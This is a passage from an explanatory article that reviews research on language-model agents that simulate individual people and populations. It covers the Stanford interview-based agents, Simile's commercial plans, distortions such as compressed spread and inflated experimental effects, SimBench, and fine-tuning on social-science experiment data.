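Retrieval and inference nevertheless don't fully explain the agents' accuracy. In the first analysis, with GPT-4o, the researchers removed the 30 survey questions whose answers were most likely to appear in the transcripts. Interview agents still scored 0.095 higher than agents given only demographic facts, on a scale where 1 means that an agent matches a participant's answers as well as the participant does two weeks later. When the researchers removed another 30 questions whose answers were easiest to infer, the lead fell only to 0.080. With Claude Opus 5.5, interview agents were 5 percentage points ahead even on questions whose answers the transcript neither stated nor clearly implied.

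Park and colleagues do not establish what causes the remaining lead. It may come from combining weak clues. A remark about a neighbor or a boss might not justify a firm conclusion about someone's trust in institutions, but many such remarks together could make one answer somewhat more likely than another. If so, the agents depend heavily on what the language model has already learned about which experiences and opinions go together, and they should do worst for people who don't fit those patterns.

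### Simile's shorter interviews

Simile cannot easily interview everyone for two hours. Park told Latent Space that the company collects data from tens of thousands of people every week. At the $60 per person that Stanford paid for the first phase, even 10,000 people a week would cost $600,000. Park told Sequoia Capital that Simile's commercial process has about 15 minutes per person. In the Stanford script, the life story and the follow-up questions about turning points would take all of that time.

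The closest published evidence is a test in which the Stanford researchers randomly deleted 80 percent of each transcript, leaving the equivalent of 24 minutes. The agents lost little accuracy. This is encouraging for Simile, but a random fifth of a two-hour interview differs from a short interview because it touches on subjects from the whole two hours and includes things people said after talking for an hour and a half.

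Simile wants to make up for the lost time with better questions. Isabella was a general language model following written instructions. According to Park, Simile is training its own interviewer to learn as much as possible about a person in as little time as possible. The training uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that lead to good results. Park did not explain how Simile measures what the interviewer has learned, and cited no published test of the interviewer.

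If the interviewer were rewarded for how well the finished agent predicts the person's answers to a set of test questions, it could learn to ask about whatever those questions cover. Test results would then overstate how well the agents predict answers to a customer's new questions. The Stanford team avoided this problem by using a script that other people had written for another purpose.

Simile also uses ordinary surveys, which Park considers efficient for views on particular topics and for questions with fixed options. The revised Stanford study directly supports this step. Agents built from survey answers predicted other survey answers about as well as agents built from interviews, and agents built from both did better than either. However, the survey-based agents had well over 100 answers to draw on, and the General Social Survey questions alone take about half an hour to answer.

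Simile can reuse an agent in other customers' studies. Park told Latent Space that the agents are not tied to any subject, because Simile tries to capture what is fundamental about a person. The Stanford results only partly support this claim. A single interview improved predictions of survey answers and personality, but in the revised study's money games, agents with an interview did no better than agents with only demographic facts.

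Park acknowledged that some facts about a person go out of date, such as how often they visited CVS in the past week, but said that other traits, such as tolerance for risk, hardly change. The Stanford study followed people for only two weeks, so it cannot show how long an agent stays accurate. Much of its interview script concerns the recent past, including last month's expenses, current debts, and changes in health or political views. A year later, an agent built from those answers would still reflect the person's circumstances at the time of the interview.

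## How simulated groups differ from real ones

The Stanford agents matched 72.8 percent of their participants' survey answers when the prompt included an interview and survey answers. But companies rarely ask about one person. They want to know how many customers would buy something, how much opinions vary, and which customers differ from each other, and agents can be wrong about all three even when they are right about most individuals.

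Suppose a city asks 200 people, 100 from the center and 100 from the suburbs, whether they support a charge for driving into the center. Seventy people from the center support it, and 30 from the suburbs do. Each person is then simulated by an agent that knows only where the person lives and gives the most likely answer for that place. All 100 agents from the center support the charge, and all 100 from the suburbs oppose it.

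The agents are right about 140 of the 200 people, or 70 percent. The total is also correct, with 100 people supporting the charge in both versions. But the simulation leaves out the 30 opponents in the center and the 30 supporters in the suburbs, which widens the gap between the two places from 40 percentage points to 100.

The city also asks about bus lanes. Again 70 people in the center and 30 in the suburbs are in favor, and within each area the two opinions are unrelated. Among the people, the correlation between the two answers is 0.16, where 0 means no connection and 1 a perfect match. Among the agents it is 1, because every agent gives the same answer to both questions. If most people in both areas said yes to a question, every agent would say yes, and the total would also be wrong, as in the earlier example of the patients and their pills.

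The agents could instead answer at random in the right proportions, so that about 70 of those from the center support the charge and 30 oppose it. The group would then look realistic, but each agent would match the person it simulates only 58 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). So a developer who adjusts agents only for individual accuracy pushes them toward the most likely answer, which makes the group less realistic. More information about each person improves both individual accuracy and the realism of the group, because an agent that knows about a suburban resident's asthma doesn't have to guess the resident's answer from their address.

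Real language models behave much like the agents in this example. When Park and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 answer for 200 participants with no information about them, it gave the same answer all 200 times on 83 percent of the questions.

### The eight distortions

Park and colleagues measured eight distortions that earlier researchers had found in simulated groups. They compared simulations based only on age, gender, race, ideology and party with agents that had both an interview and survey answers.

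| Distortion | Measure | Demographic simulation | Interview and survey | Participants | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased averages | Distance from participants' average answer, in standard deviations | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 50% |
| Compressed spread | Standard deviation of answers, relative to participants' | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 | 57% |
| Wrong distribution | Steps between answer options needed to match participants' answers | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 49% |
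| Over-constraint | Average strength of correlation between two questions | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 60% |
| Collapse onto one dimension | Share of all variation that one scale captures | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 64% |
| Ideological sorting | Average strength of correlation between attitudes and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 60% |
| Inflated experimental effects | Median size of effects, relative to participants' | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 | 46% |
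| Hyper-rationality | Excess movement toward the most profitable choice in money games | 0.042 | 0.043 | 0.013 | −4% |

The last column shows how much of the gap between demographic simulation and the participants the richer data closed. For the spread of answers, demographic simulation fell short by 0.30, and the richer data reduced that shortfall by 0.17, or 57 percent. The median of the eight figures is 53.5 percent, and none of the distortions disappeared. Interviews alone closed a median of 42 percent of the gap and survey answers alone 40 percent, so each adds something the other lacks.

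The first three rows concern one question at a time. The standard deviation measures how far answers typically lie from their average. If it is one step on a five-point scale, the average answer in demographic simulation is off by about a third of a step. A compressed spread means that too few agents hold unusual views. This could mislead a company whose product a few customers would love and most would ignore, because the agents might all seem mildly interested.

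A group can have the right average and spread but the wrong distribution, so the third row measures how far the agents' answers would have to move along the scale to match the distribution of the participants' answers. A value of 0.31 is equivalent to 31 of every 100 agents moving by one option.

These values depend on the language model. In demographic simulation, the older GPT-4o lost little of the spread, while Claude Opus 5.5 lost 30 percent. A customer therefore can't assume that a more capable model will make a simulated group more realistic in every respect.

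### Opinions that fit together too neatly

The next three rows concern how opinions go together. Political scientists use the term "constraint" for how well one of a person's beliefs predicts the others. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) connects the problem to Philip Converse's 1964 argument that most people's political beliefs are only loosely connected, and that stronger constraint is found mostly among the politically engaged. When agents infer every opinion from a party label, the simulation leaves out people like the Republican in the Stanford interviews who supports abortion rights.

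Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, gave 28 language models demographic descriptions and compared their answers to 52 attitude questions with those of real people in the 2024 General Social Survey. The simulated opinions were much more tightly connected to one another than the real ones were. A single dimension explained more of the variation than it does among real people, and the weaker patterns that also shape people's opinions were missing.

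Barrie and Cerina also found that accounting for demographic traits weakened the links between opinions far more among the agents than among the people. In the example of the driving charge, the agents' two opinions are linked only through their addresses, so the link disappears among agents from the same area. Real people's opinions are also linked by experiences, values and friends that a demographic description doesn't mention.

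*Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) found a similar pattern in Europe. The study gave 14,000 agents the characteristics of European Social Survey respondents from 28 countries, with one respondent per agent. The agents' answers to 15 attitude questions varied along about five separate dimensions, while the respondents' answers varied along nearly ten.

Park and colleagues reproduced the result with agents based on demographics. One dimension captured 43 percent of the variation in these agents' answers, compared with 14 percent among participants. For agents based on both an interview and survey answers, the figure was 24 percent. That is a large improvement, but a company that used such agents to divide its customers into types would still find the types more distinct than they are.

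Random mistakes weaken the correlations between agents' opinions, which can make an inaccurate group look realistic on this measure. Agents built from the short paragraph that participants wrote about themselves had the weakest correlations in the study, but they were also the least accurate about individuals and kept only 56 percent of the spread. The researchers attribute the weak correlations to noise.

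### Flattened identity groups

A simulation can also misrepresent a group by making its members too similar or by describing them as outsiders would. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) tested for both problems in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*. They asked four language models to answer as members of 16 American groups, such as Black women, Generation Z and people with impaired vision, and compared the answers with those of 3,200 human participants. The answers were free text, whereas most earlier comparisons had used multiple-choice questions.

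The models' answers were less varied than people's on nearly every measure. When the researchers sorted 100 answers to a question into five categories, those from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 usually covered only three. When asked what life is like for a non-binary person, the models often wrote about others ignoring that person's pronouns. One real participant said their situation was more complicated because they use both "he" and "they".

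A developer can try to restore variety by raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random. This didn't work with GPT-4. At a temperature of 1.4, it produced nonsense, but its answers still varied less in meaning than people's.

The researchers also asked people to answer as members of groups they didn't belong to, to test whether the models' answers reflected outsiders' views. In 18 of 24 comparisons on what life is like with impaired vision, the models' answers were closer to these imitations than to the answers of people with impaired vision. When GPT-4 was asked to answer a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, its answer focused on being unable to see the crowds at the border. Wang and colleagues explain that online text rarely identifies its author's background, and that text that names a group may well come from someone outside it.

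Wang and colleagues also argue that flattening will persist in newer models because training rewards the most likely text. This argument is weaker than their measurements. Standard training rewards a model for assigning the right probability to each possible next word, so a model that learned perfectly would give minority answers in the right proportion. Variety can disappear later, when developers train the model to be helpful or when a prompt asks for the single best prediction. Wang and colleagues suspect that helpfulness training had this effect on the GPT models.

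Their models date from 2023 and were given nothing about a person except the group. An interview should help with both problems, but Park and colleagues tested this only in part. They found almost no difference in accuracy between men and women. Between racial groups, the gap was 1.8 percentage points for agents based on demographics and 3.6 for agents based on interviews, about the same as the gap in how consistently participants repeated their own answers. But the agents chose from fixed options, so the study doesn't show whether an agent based on an interview would still sound like an outsider when answering in its own words.

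### Why the money games did not improve

Hyper-rationality is the only distortion that richer data did not reduce. For each of the five games, Park and colleagues worked out which choice would earn a player the most. They measured how much closer the agents' average came to that choice than the participants' average did, counted the result as zero if the agents were further away, and averaged the results over the games. The participants' figure, 0.013, is how far they moved toward the most profitable choices when they played again two weeks later.

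Most of the agents' excess comes from one game. Each of four players receives $4 and can put any part of it into a common pot, which the researchers double and divide equally. A player gets back only 50 cents of each dollar they contribute, so someone who cared only about money would contribute nothing. Participants contributed 74 percent of their money, while the agents contributed 56 percent, with or without the richer data. Averaged over five games, this difference of 0.18 accounts for 0.036 of the total excess of about 0.042.

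In another game, the agents were less rational than people by the same standard. A player receives $3 and can send any of it to a partner, who gets three times that amount and may return some. Partners returned 47 percent on average, more than the third needed for the sender to break even, so senders would have earned the most by sending everything. Participants sent 68 percent, and agents with the richer data sent 52 percent. The measure does not count this error because the agents erred toward the less profitable choice.

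The researchers trace both results to the language model's default behavior. With no information about a person, Claude Opus 5.5 sent half the money in one game and contributed half in the other. It also cooperated every time in the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players can cooperate or try to gain at the other's expense. Richer data changed its behavior only in the prisoner's dilemma, where 98 percent of agents cooperated in demographic simulation and 70 percent did with an interview and survey answers, close to the 64 percent among participants. "Hyper-rationality" is therefore a misleading name for the agents' behavior in these games, because they mostly kept to an even split regardless of whom they were simulating.

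### Exaggerated effects in experiments

Companies and researchers also want to know what would happen if they changed something, such as the wording of a message. Park and colleagues tested this with five published randomized controlled trials, in which chance decides who sees which version. They chose the five from 41 studies that another team was repeating, before that team had any results, so they couldn't pick the experiments that were easiest to reproduce.

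The nursing home experiment tests whether people are more eager to assign blame when a harmful act was deliberate. Another tests whether people expect to be less upset about missing a bonus if a coin flip decided it. In a third, participants recall either stepping into a quarrel between friends or staying out of it, and judge whether intervening helps. A fourth tests whether people are more willing to harm a stranger for money if the stranger's description leaves out personal details. The last tests whether having more power over a client makes someone trust the client less.

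Cohen's *d* measures the size of each effect as the difference between the two conditions divided by the standard deviation. Among participants, the effects ranged from 0.04 to 0.90. The agents with an interview and survey answers exaggerated them by a median factor of 4.9, and demographic simulation by 8.2. The compressed spread is one reason, because dividing by a smaller standard deviation gives a larger result. But a spread 0.70 times that of participants, as in the survey questions, would inflate an effect by a factor of only 1.4, so most of the exaggeration would have to have other causes.

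The agents were much better at ranking the effects. The correlation between simulated and real effect sizes was 0.92 for agents with both kinds of data. A high correlation is compatible with the inflation, since agents that made every effect exactly five times too large would have a correlation of 1. Agents built from a single paragraph did about equally well, so richer data doesn't explain the good ranking. But with only five experiments, the usual 95 percent confidence interval for a correlation of 0.92 runs from 0.20 to 0.99.

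In the experiment on harming a stranger, participants' willingness hardly differed between the two descriptions (*d* = 0.04, not statistically significant). Demographic simulation produced a significant effect of 0.23 in the direction the original study reported, while agents given only survey answers produced a significant effect of 0.16 in the opposite direction. Agents given an interview, with or without survey answers, correctly showed no significant effect.

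Inflated effects are especially harmful when someone uses agents to plan a real experiment. Suppose a pharmacy wants to test a new reminder whose real effect is 0.10. Researchers commonly recruit enough people for an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect they expect, *d*, which takes about 15.7 ÷ *d*² people per group. The table shows what happens if the agents inflate the reminder's effect by the median factors from the Stanford study.

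| Source of the expected effect | Expected *d* | People per group | Chance of detecting the real effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The real effect | 0.10 | 1,570 | 80% |
| Agents with interview and survey | 0.49 | 66 | 9% |
| Demographic simulation | 0.82 | 24 | 6% |

The smaller experiments would be almost useless, because even a reminder with no effect would produce a significant result 5 percent of the time. The pharmacy would probably conclude that an effective reminder doesn't work. Dividing the agents' effects by 4.9 would not reliably fix this, because that figure is the median of five experiments and may not apply to a sixth.

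### Digital twins on unfamiliar questions

The most extensive independent test of digital twins gave much worse results. In *Digital twins are funhouse mirrors*, Peng, Brucks and colleagues (2026) built a twin of each participant by giving GPT-4.1 the person's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, reasoning, economic preferences and other subjects. Participants took nearly two and a half hours on average to answer them. The researchers then invited the participants to 19 new studies on subjects such as privacy, hiring by algorithm, luxury goods and misinformation. They compared the 1,784 people who took part with their twins on 164 outcomes.

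Peng and colleagues measured accuracy by how close a twin's answer was to the real person's, so a twin that answers 6 on a seven-point scale when the person answered 5 scores 0.833. The scores need a baseline for comparison, because even random answers score fairly well.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |
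| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |

Full twins, built from more than 500 answers, were not significantly more accurate than demographic twins, built from 14 facts (the difference was 0.002). The full twins captured differences between people better, though their correlation of 0.20 is still weak. For example, if two people rate their lack of control at 2 and 4, demographic twins might both say 3, while full twins might say 3 and 5. Every twin is off by one point, but only the full twins put the two people in the right order.

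The twins' average answers were off by 0.35 standard deviations, about the error expected from a random sample of ten people. Polling more people reduces that kind of error, but adding more twins would not remove a bias they share.

Peng and colleagues then found five patterns in the errors. The twins' answers stayed too close to the language model's defaults and varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The twins relied on demographic stereotypes. They were more accurate for people with more education and income. Their answers were more positive about human nature and technology than their participants' answers, and more accepting of hiring by algorithm. They also showed more knowledge and better reasoning than the participants, with perfect scores on some factual questions.

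The researchers registered the studies, the outcomes and the use of correlation in advance, but they found these five patterns by exploring the data afterwards. The patterns are therefore less certain than the weak correlation, although other studies had already reported similar ones.

Park and colleagues looked for the same patterns in their own agents. They found most of the patterns when the agents had little information about a person, but two reversed when the agents had both an interview and survey answers.

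| Pattern | Agents with little information | Interview and survey | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer to the model's default than to the person | 75% agreement with the default, 61% with the person | 64% and 73% | Reversed |
| Closer to a demographic stereotype than to the person | 75% agreement with the stereotype, 60% with the person | 69% and 73% | Reversed |
| Accuracy gap by education | 6.9 points | 2.7 points | Reduced to less than participants' own gap in consistency, 3.5 |
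| Accuracy gap by income | 3.7 points | 2.6 points | Reduced to less than participants' own gap, 3.9 |
| Too much trust in other people, on a scale from −1 to 1 | −0.02 | −0.05 | Mostly remains; participants scored −0.16 |
| Too little variety in answers | 0.70 | 0.87 | Reduced, but remains |
| Hyper-rationality in money games | 0.042 | 0.043 | Remains |

The row on stereotypes uses agents built from participants' short descriptions of themselves, and the other rows use demographic simulation. The reversal on stereotypes is narrow and occurs only when agents have both the interview and the survey answers. Agents with only one of these still agreed slightly more with the stereotype than with the person. The agents also showed almost no liberal or conservative lean, even in demographic simulation. The Stanford games did not test factual knowledge or errors of reasoning, so this comparison does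 not explain the twins' perfect scores.

The two studies even differ on political moderates. Peng and colleagues' twins were more accurate for moderates, but moderates were among the people the Stanford agents predicted worst. The scoring may explain this. A guess near the middle of a scale is never far from a moderate's answer, so it scores well when accuracy is measured by distance, but the Stanford survey measure required an exact match.

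Newer language models probably don't explain why richer data helped so much more at Stanford than in the study by Peng and colleagues. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, Gemini, DeepSeek and a fine-tuned GPT-4.1, and none did better overall than GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off. The Stanford researchers used the older GPT-4o, and an interview and survey answers raised its accuracy from 56 to 68 percent.

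A more likely reason is that the Stanford interviews and survey answers overlapped in subject with the questions the agents had to answer, whereas Peng and colleagues tested their twins on studies unrelated to the data they were built from. Park and colleagues accept that this matters, and write that collecting such data would not be worthwhile if, for example, the interview covered fashion and the task was about exercise.

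Agents may also seem more accurate than they are when tested on well-known experiments. Peng and colleagues tested the default effect, people's tendency to stay with the preselected option. The twins showed it strongly in a classic published experiment but not in a new one, probably because the model's training data described the classic experiment. The five experiments in the Stanford study were published between 2015 and 2017, so the training data could have included their results too, which may explain part of the 0.92 correlation. A Simile customer's question about an unreleased product is more like the new experiment, because it is new to both the model and the participants.

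## Training a model on records of human behavior

Nearly all the agents described so far run on general language models, which their developers trained to be helpful assistants. Giving such a model an interview and survey answers removed about half of the measured distortions. Simile wants to go further by training the model itself on records of what people have said and done.

Park explained the idea to Latent Space with an example from his own life. At Stanford, he lived about 40 minutes' walk from campus. An AI assistant would probably have called him an Uber or looked up bus times, but he liked to walk because it helped him think. An agent that always took the efficient option would not simulate Park accurately, and he wants Simile's models to make the same mistakes people make.

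Andrej Karpathy, one of Simile's investors, made a related point on X when the company launched. A chatbot presents one personality although its training text came from a vast number of people, so he asked why anyone would simulate one person when they could try to simulate a population. Park mainly worries that assistants are too rational, while Karpathy worries that they are too uniform. The difference matters for Simile because someone has to collect new data if general models never learned how people behave, but a developer may only need to bring that knowledge back out if the models did learn it and assistant training hides it.

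### Are helpful models worse at imitating people?

*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, compared 45 language models on questions from 20 existing datasets, whose participants came from more than 130 countries. The questions include political opinions, gambles, jokes to rate, and whether to divert a train so that it kills two people instead of five. Each model reads a description of a group and predicts what share of the group chose each answer, rather than playing an individual.

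The score compares the model's prediction with a guess that gives every answer an equal share:

score = 100 × (1 − distance from model to people ÷ distance from equal shares to people)

The distance is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares. Suppose that 70 percent of patients ignore a reminder and 30 percent act on it. Equal shares of 50 and 50 are 0.20 away from the truth. A model that predicts 80 and 20 is 0.10 away and scores 50. A model that predicts that everyone ignores the reminder is 0.30 away and scores −50. (In practice, Hu and colleagues divide by the average distance for the whole dataset, because the formula would fail on a question that splits people evenly.)

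Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest, at 40.8, and ten models scored below zero. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so today's frontier models may do better, but the differences among them still help in judging Simile's argument.

Hu and colleagues compared 13 models before and after instruction tuning. On questions where people mostly agreed, tuning raised the score by up to 40 points. The benefit shrank steadily as people disagreed more, and it disappeared at a normalized entropy of about 0.8, on a scale where 0 means everyone gives the same answer and 1 means all answers are equally common. On a question with two options, 0.8 corresponds to a split of about 76 to 24. Above 0.8, tuning made the predictions worse.

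This is good evidence for Karpathy's point and for Wang and colleagues' suspicion that helpfulness training reduces variety. Such training rewards the kind of response that people rate highest, which encourages the model to concentrate on one answer. However, part of the measured difference may come from the method, because Hu and colleagues read the untuned models' predictions from the probabilities of the answer letters but asked the tuned models to write out percentages.

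Tuning still helped the larger models overall. Hu and colleagues estimate that the narrower predictions it produced lowered scores by 1.74 points, while its other effects raised them by 6.46 points, probably because tuned models follow instructions better.

The evidence on rationality is mixed. Among eight models, the SimBench score had a correlation of 0.94 with results on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects. Models that gave more correct answers also tended to predict people better, which is some evidence against the idea that the two goals conflict. The correlation with competition mathematics was only 0.48. Extra reasoning before answering made little difference, changing Claude's score from 40.8 to 39.5 and that of OpenAI's o4-mini from 27.8 to 29.0. Hu and colleagues suspect that careful deliberation is a poor match for people's quick judgments, which is close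 to Park's view, but they did not test this explanation.

Even the best models often did worse than a guess of equal shares for every answer on Machiavellian attitudes, belief in conspiracies and ratings of jokes. They predicted stated opinions better than choices in gambles and moral dilemmas. They were also less accurate for specific groups than for the whole population, losing an average of 9.9 points for groups defined by religious practice and 1.2 for groups defined by gender. Hu and colleagues chose questions on which groups differ strongly, so the losses are probably smaller on most other questions. Simile's case for special training is therefore strongest for divided opinions, unflattering traits and narrow groups, and weakest for questions on which most people agree.

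### Interviews, purchases and experiments

Park divides Simile's training data into interviews, observed behavior and randomized controlled trials. Interviews supply details that no one would think to ask about in a survey, such as a childhood memory or a first love. Interviewees also often explain why they made a decision, but interviews record only what people say about themselves.

Observed behavior includes purchases and data collected from the web. It shows how often people do something, which a model trained on online opinions may get wrong. When the hosts asked which social network's data he would choose, Park picked Facebook, because he thinks people are more guarded on LinkedIn and play a role on Twitter. Simile is also discussing with customers how it might use their records.

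Records of behavior do not show what would happen if a company changed something. Suppose a pharmacy finds that patients who received reminders collected their pills more often. The reminders may have worked, or the pharmacy may have sent them only to patients who had installed its app, and those patients may already have been more organized. A model trained on these records would learn to associate reminders with collected pills, and could greatly overestimate how much reminders would help other patients.

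A randomized controlled trial avoids this problem because it assigns the reminder at random. Park considers trials perhaps the most important of the three kinds of data. He says an executive who hears that sales will collapse in two quarters wants to know how to prevent it, and a forecast alone doesn't help with that. Trials are also scarce, since usually only one version of events takes place.

Simile runs its own studies. In one design that Park described, participants shop in an online store and receive whatever they buy. These purchases have real consequences, so they are closer to ordinary behavior than answers about what someone would buy. Park told Sequoia Capital that Simile also has a large collection of trials from social science and pricing research, and that it wants a model that can predict the result of any trial.

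A trial can measure what people say without measuring what they do. If researchers randomly show people one of two advertisements and ask how likely they are to buy the product, they learn how the advertisement changes people's answers. They would have to measure purchases to learn how it changes what people buy. The largest public dataset that Simile's founders have helped to build consists mostly of questions about what people say.

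### One model for people and one for populations

Park says Simile always trains two models, one for individuals and one for populations. Both receive a description of a person or group and a stimulus, such as a survey question or an advertisement. He didn't explain why Simile needs both, but one reason may be that the agents that best match individuals can misrepresent the group, as in the example of the driving charge.

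*Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the same conflict with ten imaginary 42-year-old men who answer a question on a scale from 0 to 2. Five answer 0, two answer 1 and three answer 2. A model given only their age and sex has the same information about each man, so its best prediction for the group gives the three answers probabilities of 50, 20 and 30 percent.

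Each guess can be scored by how close it comes to the real answer, as a share of the scale. A model that draws answers at random from the correct probabilities describes the group perfectly, but its guesses about individuals would be 54 percent accurate on average. A model that always answers 1 would be 60 percent accurate, although only two of the ten men gave that answer.

### Learning from 210 experiments

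Kolluri and colleagues, including Park and Bernstein, wanted to know whether a model trained on past experiments could predict new ones. They took their data from Time-sharing Experiments for the Social Sciences, a program supported by the US National Science Foundation that runs experiments on nationally representative samples. They found 321 studies in its public archive.

The researchers had an AI agent (in the usual sense of a program that carries out tasks) read each study's documents and write code to convert the data into text. This worked for 210 studies. The resulting dataset, SocSci210, contains 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants, about seven per person. The program accepted a conversion if the code ran without errors and produced output, and the researchers deliberately corrected nothing by hand, so some of the converted data may contain mistakes.

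Each training example contains facts about a participant, what the participant saw, and the participant's answer. In one example, the participant is a 29-year-old woman who lives in a household of six and describes herself as somewhat liberal. She reads about Emily, the daughter of two factory workers, who is about to attend a highly ranked university and will graduate without debt. She then rates from 1 to 6 how likely she would be to recommend that Emily study history. In another study, participants give their first reaction to an electric Hyundai. The studies are randomized experiments, but the answers are mostly ratings and stated intentions.

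The main training method, supervised fine-tuning, adjusts the model to give the participant's real answer a higher probability. The penalty for each example is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to that answer. The penalty is 1.61 if *p* is 0.2 and 0.69 if *p* is 0.5. For the ten men, the average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities are exactly 50, 20 and 30 percent, so this method teaches the model to match the group.

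In another method, the researchers paired a participant's answer with a different answer that someone else gave to the same question, and trained the model to prefer the participant's own. This emphasizes how people differ. In a third method, GPT-4o-mini wrote a short explanation of why each participant might have answered as they did, and the model learned to produce the explanation before the answer.

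Kolluri and colleagues trained two fairly small open models, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and Qwen2.5 with 14 billion. They used 170 studies for training and 40 others for testing. The table shows the test results. Accuracy measures how close the predictions came to individuals' real answers, so these percentages are not comparable with the Stanford survey results, which count exact matches. Distance measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far the predicted answers would have to move to match the distribution of real ones.

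| Method | Accuracy for individuals | Distance for groups |
|---|---|---|
| Equal chance for every answer | 61.2% | 0.203 |
| Qwen before fine-tuning | 72.9% | 0.205 |
| Qwen, told to reason first | 72.7% | 0.166 |
| Qwen, fine-tuned on answers | 69.5% | 0.151 |
| Qwen, fine-tuned on contrasts | 74.0% | 0.181 |
| GPT-4o | 72.9% | 0.174 |
| GPT-4o with five people's answers to a similar question | 73.2% | 0.161 |
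| Real answers, resampled | – | 0.125 |

Before fine-tuning, Qwen predicted groups' answers no better than assigning every answer an equal chance would. Fine-tuning on real answers cut the distance between its predictions and the groups' answers by 26 percent, to 13 percent below GPT-4o's. The last row shows how far a new random sample of the real answers would typically be from the original. Fine-tuning closed about two-thirds of the gap between Qwen's initial distance and that benchmark.

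The fine-tuned Qwen's advantage is smaller when the other models get better prompts. It was 6 percent better than GPT-4o with examples, and 9 percent better than the original Qwen when that model reasoned first. That is still a good result for a small model, but better prompts could achieve some of the 26 percent improvement without fine-tuning.

As in the example of the ten men, the method that was best for groups reduced accuracy for individuals, while the contrasts did the opposite. GPT-4o was accurate partly because its answers stayed near the middle of the scale. Their standard deviation was 0.154, compared with 0.192 for people and 0.195 for the fine-tuned Llama. Fine-tuning on real answers can therefore correct the narrow spread that appears when agents have only demographic information.

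The gains were much larger when the model had been trained on part of the experiment. When the researchers trained Llama on three-quarters of the conditions and tested it on the rest, fine-tuning with explanations reduced the distance by 71 percent, from 0.219 to 0.063. The reduction was 49 percent for new questions in familiar experiments and at most 30 percent for entirely new studies, where the explanations didn't help. A company that has tested 20 reminders could expect useful predictions about a twenty-first, but less useful ones about a product unlike anything in the training data.

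Park told Latent Space that Simile does not sell this model, because the project was open science. But Bain gave nearly identical figures for the data behind the CVS program. This could be because Simile trained a separate commercial model on the same public dataset.

### From matching answers to predicting effects

A model can describe the answers in each condition fairly well and still be wrong about the difference between conditions, which is usually what an experiment is meant to measure. With a standard deviation of 0.192, an effect of *d* = 0.2 would move the average answer by only about 0.04. The fine-tuned Qwen's distance of 0.151 is almost four times as large. The model might still predict the effect correctly, because errors that are the same in both conditions cancel out, but neither measure in the table tests this.

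Park and colleagues cite *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) as evidence that simulations can sometimes predict the outcomes of interventions the model has not seen, but tend to exaggerate effects. Robb Willer, one of the paper's four authors, also worked on the Stanford study and holds equity in Simile.

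Kolluri and colleagues summarize earlier research, including a 2024 preprint by the same four researchers, in similar terms. Simulations overestimated effects by a factor of 2 to 10 and got the direction of significant effects wrong 10 to 32 percent of the time. A company that only wants to choose the best of ten messages might tolerate exaggerated effects, because the order could still be right. Getting the direction wrong is more serious, because the company could choose a message that puts customers off.

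### Centaur outside the laboratory

Researchers outside Simile also want a general model of human behavior. Binz and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on Psych-101, a collection of more than 10 million choices by 60,000 participants in 160 psychology experiments. They described the resulting model, Centaur, in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025).

Hu and colleagues used SimBench to test how well this training carries over to other kinds of questions. Centaur scored 8.54. An ordinary instruction-tuned version of the same 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 16.56, although nobody had trained it specifically to imitate people. Both beat the original model, but Centaur kept more of the variety in answers to questions that divide people, while the ordinary version did better on questions where people agree.

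The result counts against the assumption that a model trained on a great deal of human behavior will predict human behavior in general. It doesn't show that Centaur is bad at predicting laboratory choices, because SimBench contains many surveys and few tasks like those in Psych-101. Hu and colleagues think the best simulators will have to combine the two kinds of training. Simile hopes to predict behavior "in any situation", so the range of its data may matter more than the number of people in it.

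### What fine-tuning added at Stanford

SocSci210 contains only demographic facts about each participant. In the 2026 revision of their study, Park and colleagues trained a model on much richer information, the interviews and survey answers of their 1,052 participants. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, using a method called LoRA. LoRA leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small addition to it, here 117 million parameters, or 0.43 percent of the model.

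The researchers divided the participants into five groups, trained the model on four and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested it on every group. The model was never given the tested person's answer to a question, but it was trained on about 840 other people's answers to the same question.

| Method | Information about the person | Survey accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | None | 59.3% |
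| Fine-tuned Qwen | Demographics | 62.2% |
| Qwen before fine-tuning | Interview and survey | 69.0% |
| Decision trees | Demographics and survey | 72.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, prompt only | Interview and survey | 72.8% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen | Interview and survey | 75.2% |
| Participants, two weeks later | – | 79.5% |

Fine-tuning raised accuracy by 6.2 percentage points when the model had a person's interview and survey answers. Giving the fine-tuned model that information instead of demographics raised accuracy by 13 points. Knowing more about the person therefore helped about twice as much as fine-tuning, which supports Simile's decision to collect data from real people.

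Decision trees, an older method that combines many small sets of yes-or-no rules, nearly matched Claude, although they cost very little to run and use no general knowledge about the world. With only 200 people's answers to the target question, they reached 69.8 percent, slightly more than Claude achieved with an interview alone. A customer that already has detailed survey data on its panel could put a new question to 200 members and predict the other members' answers about as well. Agents are more valuable when a customer cannot ask anyone or has too many questions to ask.

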